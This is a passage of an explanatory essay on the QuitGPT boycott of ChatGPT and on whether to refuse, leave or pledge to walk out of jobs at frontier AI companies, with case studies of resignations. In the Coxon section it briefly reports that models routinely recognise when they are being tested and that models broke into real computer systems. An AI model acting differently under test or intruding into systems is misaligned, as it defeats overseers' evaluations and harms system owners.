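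The delay is weak evidence that the boycott had an effect. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI originally hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so it had already missed the target when QuitGPT started. The boycott may have lengthened the delay, but so may competition from Gemini or the advertisements OpenAI had begun to show in ChatGPT.

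By autumn, growth had picked up again. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT. As Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, that figure includes business customers, while February's 50 million did not. The two figures therefore don't show that the number of paying users doubled.

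OpenAI separately reported more than nine million paying business users in February. Adding these to the consumer subscribers gives about 59 million, so the total probably grew by around 70% in nine months. Even this comparison is rough. According to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divide between consumers and businesses, or whether they include education accounts.

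Many of the new subscribers also pay less. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements and forecast that it would help bring the company to 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026. A person on the $8 plan pays $96 a year instead of $240. If the December total was close to 100 million, OpenAI was well short of its forecast even with business customers included. Companies miss ambitious forecasts for many reasons, so a shortfall would not by itself show that QuitGPT had an effect.

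The boycott may still have had an effect, since ChatGPT might have grown faster without it. But any loss was small enough for ordinary growth to hide.

### Romero's estimate of the cost

In March, Romero estimated how much the boycott could cost OpenAI. He supposed that ten million people would leave ChatGPT, a deliberately high number. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, so he assumed that 500,000 of the ten million would be subscribers. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month.

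He compared this with OpenAI's revenue target of about $30 billion for the year and got 0.33%. The correct figure is 0.4%, since $10 million a month is $120 million a year. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that the boycott was "a rounding error" for OpenAI.

OpenAI has since done better than its target required. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to the investment research site Sacra, and about $10 billion in the third. That makes $22.4 billion in nine months, and the last quarter would add $12.5 billion at September's rate. Romero's imaginary boycott would cost OpenAI $30 million a quarter, about 1% of the increase in its revenue between the second and third quarters.

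The 5% is the weakest part of the estimate. QuitGPT appealed mainly to subscribers, so its supporters may have been more likely than other users to pay. If a fifth of the ten million had subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $480 million a year, or 1.6% of the target. But nobody had shown anywhere near ten million departures, and the organisers' own estimate of 200,000 cancellations is less than half of Romero's 500,000.

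Romero also considers how many people would have to leave before everyone else followed. He borrows a threshold from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, who had groups of 20 people settle on a shared convention and then planted people who pushed for a new one. Everyone else switched when the planted people made up a quarter of the group, but nobody did when they made up a fifth. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users in February would have been 225 million people. Romero admits that the experiment is a poor guide to consumer products, because its players needed to agree with one another, while a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude whatever other people do.

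Campaigners may do better by targeting large contracts. According to QuitGPT's organisers, a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose as much revenue as if about 4,200 people had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions.

### Where people who leave ChatGPT go

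Nobody has published a survey of where QuitGPT's supporters went. The campaign suggested Gemini, Claude and chatbots it considered more private, such as Confer, Alpine and Proton's Lumo, and strongly advised against Grok. "We are not an anti-AI movement," the organisers told Psst.org, and most supporters could follow their advice without giving up AI.

An earlier survey gives some idea of where people go when they leave ChatGPT for ordinary reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) recruited chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and asked whether they had switched from another main chatbot. Among those who had moved from ChatGPT to one of four rivals, 18 chose Gemini, 11 Claude, six Mistral and five Grok.

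Forty people are too few to give reliable percentages, and most were heavy users. The survey was open only to current chatbot users, so it leaves out anyone who quit chatbots altogether. It therefore can't show how often leaving ChatGPT reduces AI use. But 29 of the 40 went to Google or Anthropic, which is not encouraging for people who want to slow AI development.

The survey also found that 82% of users had used two or more chatbots in the past six months. Romero reports that only about one in five chatbot users in general had more than one app. For people who already use several chatbots, joining QuitGPT may only mean taking their questions to Claude instead of ChatGPT, and they may return when OpenAI releases a better model.

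### How to separate the boycott from competition

Researchers could learn a lot more from card payment data, which Liaukonytė and colleagues used to study Spotify. They could compare the number of cancellations after February 28 with the number they would expect based on earlier months. They would also need to track people for several months after they cancelled, because OpenAI loses only $20 when someone comes back after a month.

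The timing of cancellations would also help identify their cause. A better Gemini model would draw people away gradually after its release, while a boycott over the Pentagon deal should cause a sudden jump in cancellations that weekend. But the jump would not show whether people left because they were angry with OpenAI or because they had seen Claude in the news.

A better test is to compare cancellations in strongly Democratic and strongly Republican counties. QuitGPT began as a protest against donations to Trump, so if it drove cancellations, they should have risen more in the Democratic counties. There is no obvious reason why losses to Gemini would follow the same pattern. If cancellations rose equally in both groups, the boycott would be a less likely explanation.

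OpenAI could answer much of the question, since it knows who cancelled, when, and how many returned. It could also ask a random sample of former subscribers why they left and what they use now. Their choice of replacement would help distinguish people following QuitGPT's advice, which ruled out Grok, from people who only wanted a better or less restricted chatbot and had no reason to avoid it.

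## Refusing or leaving a job at an AI company

An AI company depends far more on one engineer than on one customer, especially if the engineer has rare skills. But if the engineer refuses the job, the company can hire somebody else, perhaps somebody who worries less about safety. People who fear advanced AI therefore disagree about whether to refuse these jobs or take them.

### Ways of refusing

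Turning down a job offer is the cheapest way to refuse to work at an AI company, because the applicant has no shares in the company to lose. The company won't learn the reason unless the applicant gives it.

An employee can also stay and refuse certain projects, such as military contracts. They keep their salary, but they need a manager willing to give them other work, and they may miss out on a promotion if they refuse too often. Refusing as a group is safer. Google DeepMind staff held a union vote in May 2026, a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026).

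An employee who leaves quietly withholds their labour and stays on good terms with former colleagues. Leaving publicly also lets them warn people, though they may find it harder to get another job, and the warning probably works only once. Employees can also sign a conditional pledge, a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have made it, and keep working until then.

A resignation does little to slow AI if the person then joins a competitor. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026) says people who leave a leading AI company often do this and usually collect a large bonus. Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon contract, declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

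### Which jobs speed up AI

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has written the most detailed guide to these choices, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). The guide says that most jobs at these companies help to bring powerful AI closer. Training larger models on more data probably contributes most. Fine-tuning a finished model or building products on it contributes less directly, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

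Sales, fundraising, recruitment and office management also help a company grow. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs, along with research on making models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. It is much more positive about safety research, some policy jobs, and security work that stops thieves or foreign governments from stealing a model.

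The boundary between work on safety and work on capabilities (what a model is able to do) is often unclear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers generally consider this a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and so easier to sell. Policy staff may help a government write sensible rules, but they work for a company that those rules would restrict. Whether a support job helps with safety depends on the team it supports, so someone who organises a safety team's work is contributing to safety.

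Many people who help train AI models are hired through contractors, often to classify text or rate answers. A company can usually give this work to somebody else within days, and the person who refuses it may badly need the money. A surgeon or physicist who writes difficult training problems is harder to replace. Contract workers may not know whose model they are training, which makes it hard to refuse work for a particular company. Refusing work like that of the Kenyan workers who classified text, whose pay Andy Balaam criticises, may also make a model less safe rather than less capable.

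### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a person refused it. Suppose that a worker would contribute an amount V. If they refuse, the chance that the company fills the post is p, and the replacement is q times as productive. The company can expect to get pqV from the replacement, so refusing removes:

V(1 − pq)

If p and q are both 0.9, the company still gets 81% of the work, so refusing removes 19%. If an engineer would have brought the next model forward by ten days, refusing the job delays it by about two days.

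MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to good work. A doctor called Sophie would save ten lives a week at a charity, but if she turned the job down, the charity would hire somebody who saved nine, so her real contribution is one life a week. MacAskill, who helped found 80,000 Hours, also uses the argument to defend some controversial jobs. If Sophie refused to work for a petrochemical company, someone else would take the job and the company would probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. She might therefore do more good by accepting and giving away much of her salary. He does not extend this defence to jobs he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing.

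80,000 Hours later decided that people were taking the argument too far. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm, and apologised for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect is close to zero. Employers often can't find anyone suitable, and their first choice is probably better than their second. The charity's current review adds that AI companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests they are short of talent.

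The formula leaves out hiring time. If an engineer would have stayed for four years and the company takes three months to find a replacement, the post is empty for a sixteenth of those four years. The refusal then removes about 24% of V instead of 19%.

The effect of a refusal also depends heavily on who refuses. Turner believes that a few stars drive most of the progress at AI companies, and that Google would care more about losing ten of them than about losing a hundred ordinary research engineers. If a replacement could do only 30% of what a star does, and the company had a 90% chance of finding one, the star's refusal would remove 73% of V.

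The effect on the industry also depends on where the replacement comes from. If OpenAI fills a post by hiring from Google DeepMind, DeepMind loses a researcher and the industry as a whole may see no net gain. If it hires a physicist who would otherwise have studied stars, the industry gains a researcher. A resignation can also influence colleagues who already had doubts or discourage people from applying, but only if they hear about it.

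An AI system may soon fill the job that someone refuses or leaves. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". As AI does more of the research, p and q both rise towards 1, so a refusal takes less and less away from the company.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, imagined a case in which refusing a job makes things worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, and his wife's job puts a strain on the family that is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to a rival who would pursue the research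 more zealously.

In the formula, p is 1 and q is more than 1. If the rival would do 20% more than George, George's refusal adds 20% of V to the research. Utilitarians judge an action by how much well-being it produces, so they have to say that George should take the job. Williams thinks many people would doubt that answer, and is struck that a utilitarian would find it obvious.

Williams thought the case showed that utilitarianism leaves out the important idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. For a utilitarian, George is as responsible for research he could have prevented as for research he carries out, which Williams calls negative responsibility. What George has to do with his own life then depends on his rival's plans. If George's opposition to these weapons is one of his deepest commitments, Williams argues, it is absurd to expect him to drop it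 whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation. He would no longer be acting on his own convictions, and Williams describes this as an attack on his integrity.

A critic might call George squeamish for putting his conscience before his children and the people the weapons might kill. Williams answers that the critic treats George's feelings as mere discomfort, whereas George takes them as a sign that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

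Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting the other one himself, and Williams says the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should. A safety researcher who believes joining Anthropic would make human extinction less likely may feel more like Jim than George. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford replies to Williams that any reasonable morality will ask people to set aside their commitments in an emergency.

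George's case also differs from most refusals of AI jobs because nobody would notice his. Williams dismisses the refusal's effect on other people for that reason, but a well-known AI researcher who refuses a job may influence many others. The argument from integrity applies only to someone with a real commitment, so an engineer with vague doubts about AI would not betray much by working on it.

### The dispute over joining

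80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether people should work at a frontier company. It thinks some of these jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, because safety researchers there can use newer models and far more computing power than they could elsewhere. But it warns that employees might contribute to a catastrophe, and suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up AI, as a rule of thumb. It lists government institutes, universities and independent research groups as alternatives.

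The review discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The review's comparisons between the companies are based on their conduct up to about 2024, before the dispute with the Pentagon.

Three surveys of experts informed the review, and 80,000 Hours published one of them, *Anonymous advice*. The charity asked 22 people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. One said the main effect of such work is "to hasten the destruction of everything", and that this outweighs anything a worried employee might learn or change. Another thought a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their work did harm. A third approved of taking such a job only if the person kept friends who worry about AI, since people who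 join these companies can gradually come to think the danger is overblown without hearing a good argument for that view. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed, and half of them didn't answer, so the replies show the range of opinion but not which view is most common.

One respondent argued that a single extra researcher hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would increase the field by one part in 6,000. This calculation gives every researcher equal weight, although a person with access to a frontier company's computers probably advances AI much more than a typical academic. The harm could also be so large that one part in 6,000 of it would be serious. The respondent thought the benefits of a worried person gaining skills and influence were larger than the harm, but 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to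 justify unethical work.

Opponents of joining say that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that no company knows how to control such AI. They doubt that safety staff can avoid helping, because the company can use their discoveries to make its products more useful and cite their work as a reason why it is safe to carry on. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* takes this view. Opponents also reject joining to gain experience, arguing that anyone good enough to get one of these jobs could already do useful research elsewhere.

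80,000 Hours has replied to such criticism that it advertises only the jobs that fit its review. In the online discussion *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a critic suggested that it should at least mark these jobs as high-risk, or make readers see the review before the advertisements. That would take very little effort and would help people who find a job through the website and assume that the charity approves of the employer.

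Some campaigners beg employees of AI companies to quit. The usual reply is that a replacement would be nearly as good at making AI more powerful but care much less about safety, so worried employees should stay until there are enough of them to press for a pause.

This reply can be right even if a job does more harm than good. Suppose a researcher adds 8 units of risk by making AI more capable and removes 3 by making it safer. The company has a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would be 90% as good at the capability work and 50% as good at the safety work. On average, quitting would avoid 1.52 units of risk from the capability work but add 1.65 from the lost safety work, slightly increasing the total. If the replacement would be only 80% as good at the capability work, quitting would avoid 2.24 units and reduce the total.

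Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately enough to settle such a close case, and an employee who likes the job will be tempted to choose estimates that justify staying. 80,000 Hours adds that most people think it wrong to do serious harm even if somebody else would do it anyway, and gives the example of shooting a person whom a hitman is about to kill.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he accepted much of the case against doing so. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and says a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. But he expected to help by working on the document that describes how Claude should behave. He also thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he would consider working at a harmful company if his job there did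 good.

Carlsmith's position is consistent, because one job can have a different effect from the company as a whole. But it depends on his judgement that the good he does outweighs the harm of any help he gives Anthropic in attracting staff and public trust. He acknowledges this risk, and published his reservations partly so that people would not mistake his move for full approval.

### Influence from within

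Many people who take these jobs hope to make the company more careful. 80,000 Hours considers this a possible bonus but a poor main reason to join. It suggests employees can help by raising concerns with colleagues, but expects this often won't make a difference.

Turner argues that influence from within has failed at Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, once tried to give the company a legal structure partly independent of Google. After Google refused, he decided to win its trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when it made decisions about safety. But the contract that Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026 set no binding limits on the Pentagon. Its wording was that the military "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and it gave Google no power to stop such uses. Hassabis and Google's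 chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and both stayed at Google after it signed the contract.

OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In 2024 several senior safety staff left, reportedly in part because the team had not received the promised computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

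Both cases suggest that a company will override its safety staff when a lot of money or government favour is at stake. They are weaker evidence that influence never works, because successes are harder to see. Turner reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Hassabis may also have prevented something worse, though Turner thinks the contract was already close to the worst he could imagine. Turner accepts that Anthropic kept its limits under the same pressure, so commitments can hold if leaders are willing to lose business over them.

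Junior staff have much less influence than Hassabis. They may not see the most sensitive information, and anyone who plans to raise the alarm in a crisis has to judge when to do it. The company may move them off sensitive work if they speak too early, but if they wait for clearer evidence, it may be too late. Working at the company can also change their minds, because their colleagues believe in its mission and part of everyone's pay rises with its value.

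An employee can guard against this by writing down, before joining, what the company would have to do to make them leave. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 proposal, describes a researcher who does this, tells their boss, and then stays when the company does what they wrote down. If the researcher promises to leave next time, the boss has less reason to believe them.

### Conditional pledges

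An engineer who resigns alone loses a salary and barely slows the company down. The same engineer might happily walk out with 200 colleagues, and they might feel the same way, but nobody wants to go first. Google and OpenAI staff made a similar point in an open letter about the Pentagon's demands. They wrote that the government's strategy for dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

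A conditional pledge lets people find out where others stand before they risk anything. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would ask researchers to promise to stop advancing AI for some number of months if enough people at every frontier company signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would check where each person worked but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies.

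The proposal doesn't specify how many signatures are needed or how long the pause would last. It lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Requiring enough signatures at every one means that a shortfall at a single company would block the whole plan. If the threshold were 100 and six companies had 500 signatures each, 99 at the seventh would leave all 3,099 people at work. Chinese researchers may face punishment from their government as well as their employer. Leaving them out would make the threshold easier to reach, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear that China would catch up.

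The website would also have to confirm where people work without revealing them to their employers, and the proposal has no safe way to do this. A message to a work email address could expose a signer. *What if AI safety employees unionised* mentions Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only once a certain number of people have named the same attacker. Similar encryption could keep signatures secret until enough people had signed, but it would not prove that the signers were real employees.

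The hardest moment would come after the pledge took effect. The promise would be difficult to enforce, and each person who made it might decide that the walkout would succeed without them. Turner thinks a company could break up a group of senior staff by offering some of them $15 million to stay, since the others would no longer know whom to rely on. He therefore based his own plan on persuading one person, Jeff Dean.

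Paying people to sign might help the pledge get enough signatures. In a dominant assurance contract, each signer gets a small payment, perhaps $500, if the pledge fails to reach its threshold, so even someone who expects it to fail is better off signing. But the payment would also attract people who wanted the money and had no intention of walking out, and $500 is tiny compared with the shares an AI researcher might lose.

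*What if AI safety employees unionised* proposes that staff publicly agree to resign if the company crosses certain red lines. These lines are difficult to choose. If a line is too minor, nobody will believe that staff would give up a fortune over it, but if it is too serious, the company may cross it only when resigning is useless. The company could also look for ways to carry on without technically crossing the line. The proposal suggests that an outside body could decide whether the company had crossed it, though staff and managers would then have to trust that body.

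A formal union would give staff more protection, but US law does not require employers to negotiate with unions over business strategy. It also lets companies hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. A strike over how fast to build AI might have even less protection. Supervisors can't join a union's bargaining unit, although leading a research team does not automatically make someone a supervisor. The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig was more optimistic and persuaded the proposal's author that a union might be possible.

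If a pledge did take effect, it might slow AI for only a few months. Companies could keep training models already under way and use AI to do some of the missing researchers' work. The proposal's author hopes that governments would use the time to act. Even if the pledge failed, a large number of signatures would show that many researchers were willing to risk their jobs. A small number would be harder to interpret, since researchers might not be worried or might be afraid of being caught.

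### Shares, visas and promises of silence

AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually over several years, so leaving early is expensive. A researcher whose $4 million of shares vest evenly over four years would lose $2.5 million by leaving after 18 months. 80,000 Hours says that such "golden handcuffs" keep some people in their jobs longer than they think right. Even after leaving, a person who still owns shares loses money if their criticism damages the company.

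Employees can make it easier to leave by living on less than they earn and not counting on shares they haven't received. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to resign and to see Anthropic's shares fall. An employer could also help by paying more in cash, so that staff would lose less if the company stopped developing more powerful models.

Leaving can be riskier for foreign staff. Many technology workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, and they generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor or change their status. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that charities could offer jobs to people who resign over safety. The jobs would have to be genuine, and a charity might suddenly need to find work and salaries for dozens of highly paid researchers.

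Some companies have also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get leavers to sign agreements that banned disparagement and barred them from saying that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. A departing employee may be able to refuse to sign, but would do well to check first whether refusing affects their shares.

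Confidentiality agreements are more common and easier to justify, since a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its research and its customers' data. They don't prevent someone from explaining in general terms why they left. When Turner described his departure, he relied on his own actions and public information, and did not quote private conversations without permission. He admits that this made his account harder to check. Carlsmith negotiated before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself.

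### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger, often while still employed. California has long protected employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and also covers reports of some dangers that break no other law. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

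The employee needs reasonable grounds for the belief and can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people within the company. The largest developers must also let employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and must update the person who reported each month on their response. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may have to rely on California's older laws, and a data labeller who works for an outside contractor does not qualify.

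The European Union protects a wider range of people, because its whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to reports that a company has broken the EU's AI Act. If an employer mistreats someone after they make a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so someone who thinks a lawful project is reckless may not qualify.

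Going to the press is riskier than going to the authorities. The EU directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not protect them. An engineer in San Francisco who gives a newspaper confidential documents about a dangerous model could therefore lose their job and face a lawsuit, even if the warning turns out to be right.

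## What resignations and refusals have achieved

Scientists refused to work on dangerous technology long before AI companies existed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener studied the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and an aircraft company later asked him for a paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. He said he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he also told the company it could ask the government for the paper, and the same work came out as a book in 1949, so his refusal probably kept nothing from the missile's designers.

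The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first. He left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. The project continued and tested a bomb about seven months later. Rotblat had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example couldn't influence them. He had much more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

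### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, out of roughly 85,000 at its parent company, signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

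Giving up Maven cost Google little at the time. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the year's revenue, although internal emails showed that executives hoped it would lead to far more. The new principles may have cost more. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

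The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and in April 2026 it signed the classified Pentagon contract that Alexander Turner resigned over. The protesters kept Google out of some military work for several years, which mattered to people who did not want to take part in it, but they don't seem to have slowed the military's use of AI much.

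### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave together worked quickly. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back in less than a week, and almost nobody had to leave.

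A walkout was easier for these employees than it usually is. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so they weren't risking unemployment, and each could see that nearly everyone else had signed. Many also stood to make money if Altman returned, because staff were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A walkout to slow AI down would instead lose them money.

The OpenAI staff's threat to resign over Sam Altman's removal did not make AI safer in any obvious way. The company's non-profit board existed partly to overrule the chief executive if he endangered its mission, and the staff showed that the board could not easily do so. Two directors who had voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

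Far fewer people left OpenAI in 2024, but they won a specific change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned that April because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to his statement in the New York Post (2024). He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements in May, Altman apologised, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

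In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. OpenAI could stop silencing former employees without delaying any models, which helps to explain why it gave way so quickly. Kokotajlo's larger complaint was that companies were rushing to build ever more powerful AI, and he won no concessions on that.

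### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Many of those who left before him were safety researchers, whose departure could make AI more dangerous. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he was withholding the kind of work that probably speeds up AI the most.

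He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He left after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later, so he could not profit by making the company's technology sound powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

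Coxon accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would eventually have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also worried that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake.

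Coxon made up his mind after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about interviews that *New York Magazine* published in October. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached, but he found that some of the people planning for it no longer expected governments to regulate in time and thought international cooperation even less likely. He was also becoming afraid of the models he was about to help train. Researchers still had to give an AI system ideas and supervise its work, but he thought a model one or two generations later might not need them.

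Coxon concluded that no company could responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His posts suggested that this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also asked other staff to rethink their work. Unlike many people who leave a frontier company, he said he was quitting the industry, so his skills did not go to a competitor.

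Several colleagues agreed with him publicly and kept their jobs. One was Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction risk Gary Marcus used to argue for a boycott. Another was Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He was speaking for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

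Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compares this with about six million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks the difference arose because colleagues confirmed what Coxon had said. Their support surely helped, since an employer can more easily discount what one unhappy departing employee says than what its own head of alignment science says.

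But the timing was also unusually good. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computer systems that summer, and OpenAI had published several worried blog posts the weekend before, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) noted. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so he had evidently prepared the announcement with some care, which is normal and doesn't make the warning less sincere.

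A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. A reporter who covers AI for Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon might agree, since he said he planned to resign and tell people but had no idea what came after that.

Anthropic's official response was a statement to CBS about the strength of its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, telling CNN on September 13 that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he did not accept Coxon's remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. That was a fair description of that week, but Anthropic did delay a training run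 in November.

### Why others left

*New York Magazine* interviewed eight people, including Coxon and Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at different times. Some feared losing control of AI, while others objected to military work or thought they could do better research elsewhere. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was most concerned about AI's effect on jobs. 不懂经 observes that many of the eight had known about the dangers when they joined, and left because they had stopped trusting the people in charge.

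Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI that is smarter than people, then moved to Anthropic, which he also left. He said OpenAI emphasised AI's benefits and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and needed to see its competitors as villains. Both used their view to justify building more powerful models. Wu and Coxon each left OpenAI for Anthropic, so at first their resignations only moved their labour from one frontier company to another.

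Kokotajlo had tried to change OpenAI from within. He found that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He described the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they gather power now by building something they admit is dangerous and promise to use it well later. They can keep putting off fulfilling that promise as long as a competitor is still in the race.

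Some of the eight have continued to work on AI risk. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded AVERI, an organisation that wants independent auditors to check the companies' safety work. If it succeeds, his departure may achieve more through AVERI than it did by depriving OpenAI of his labour.

In *The Atlantic* that October, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases, gave a more practical reason for leaving. He thought frontier companies should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. But he and his colleagues were hurrying from one release to the next and had little time to consider such a large change.

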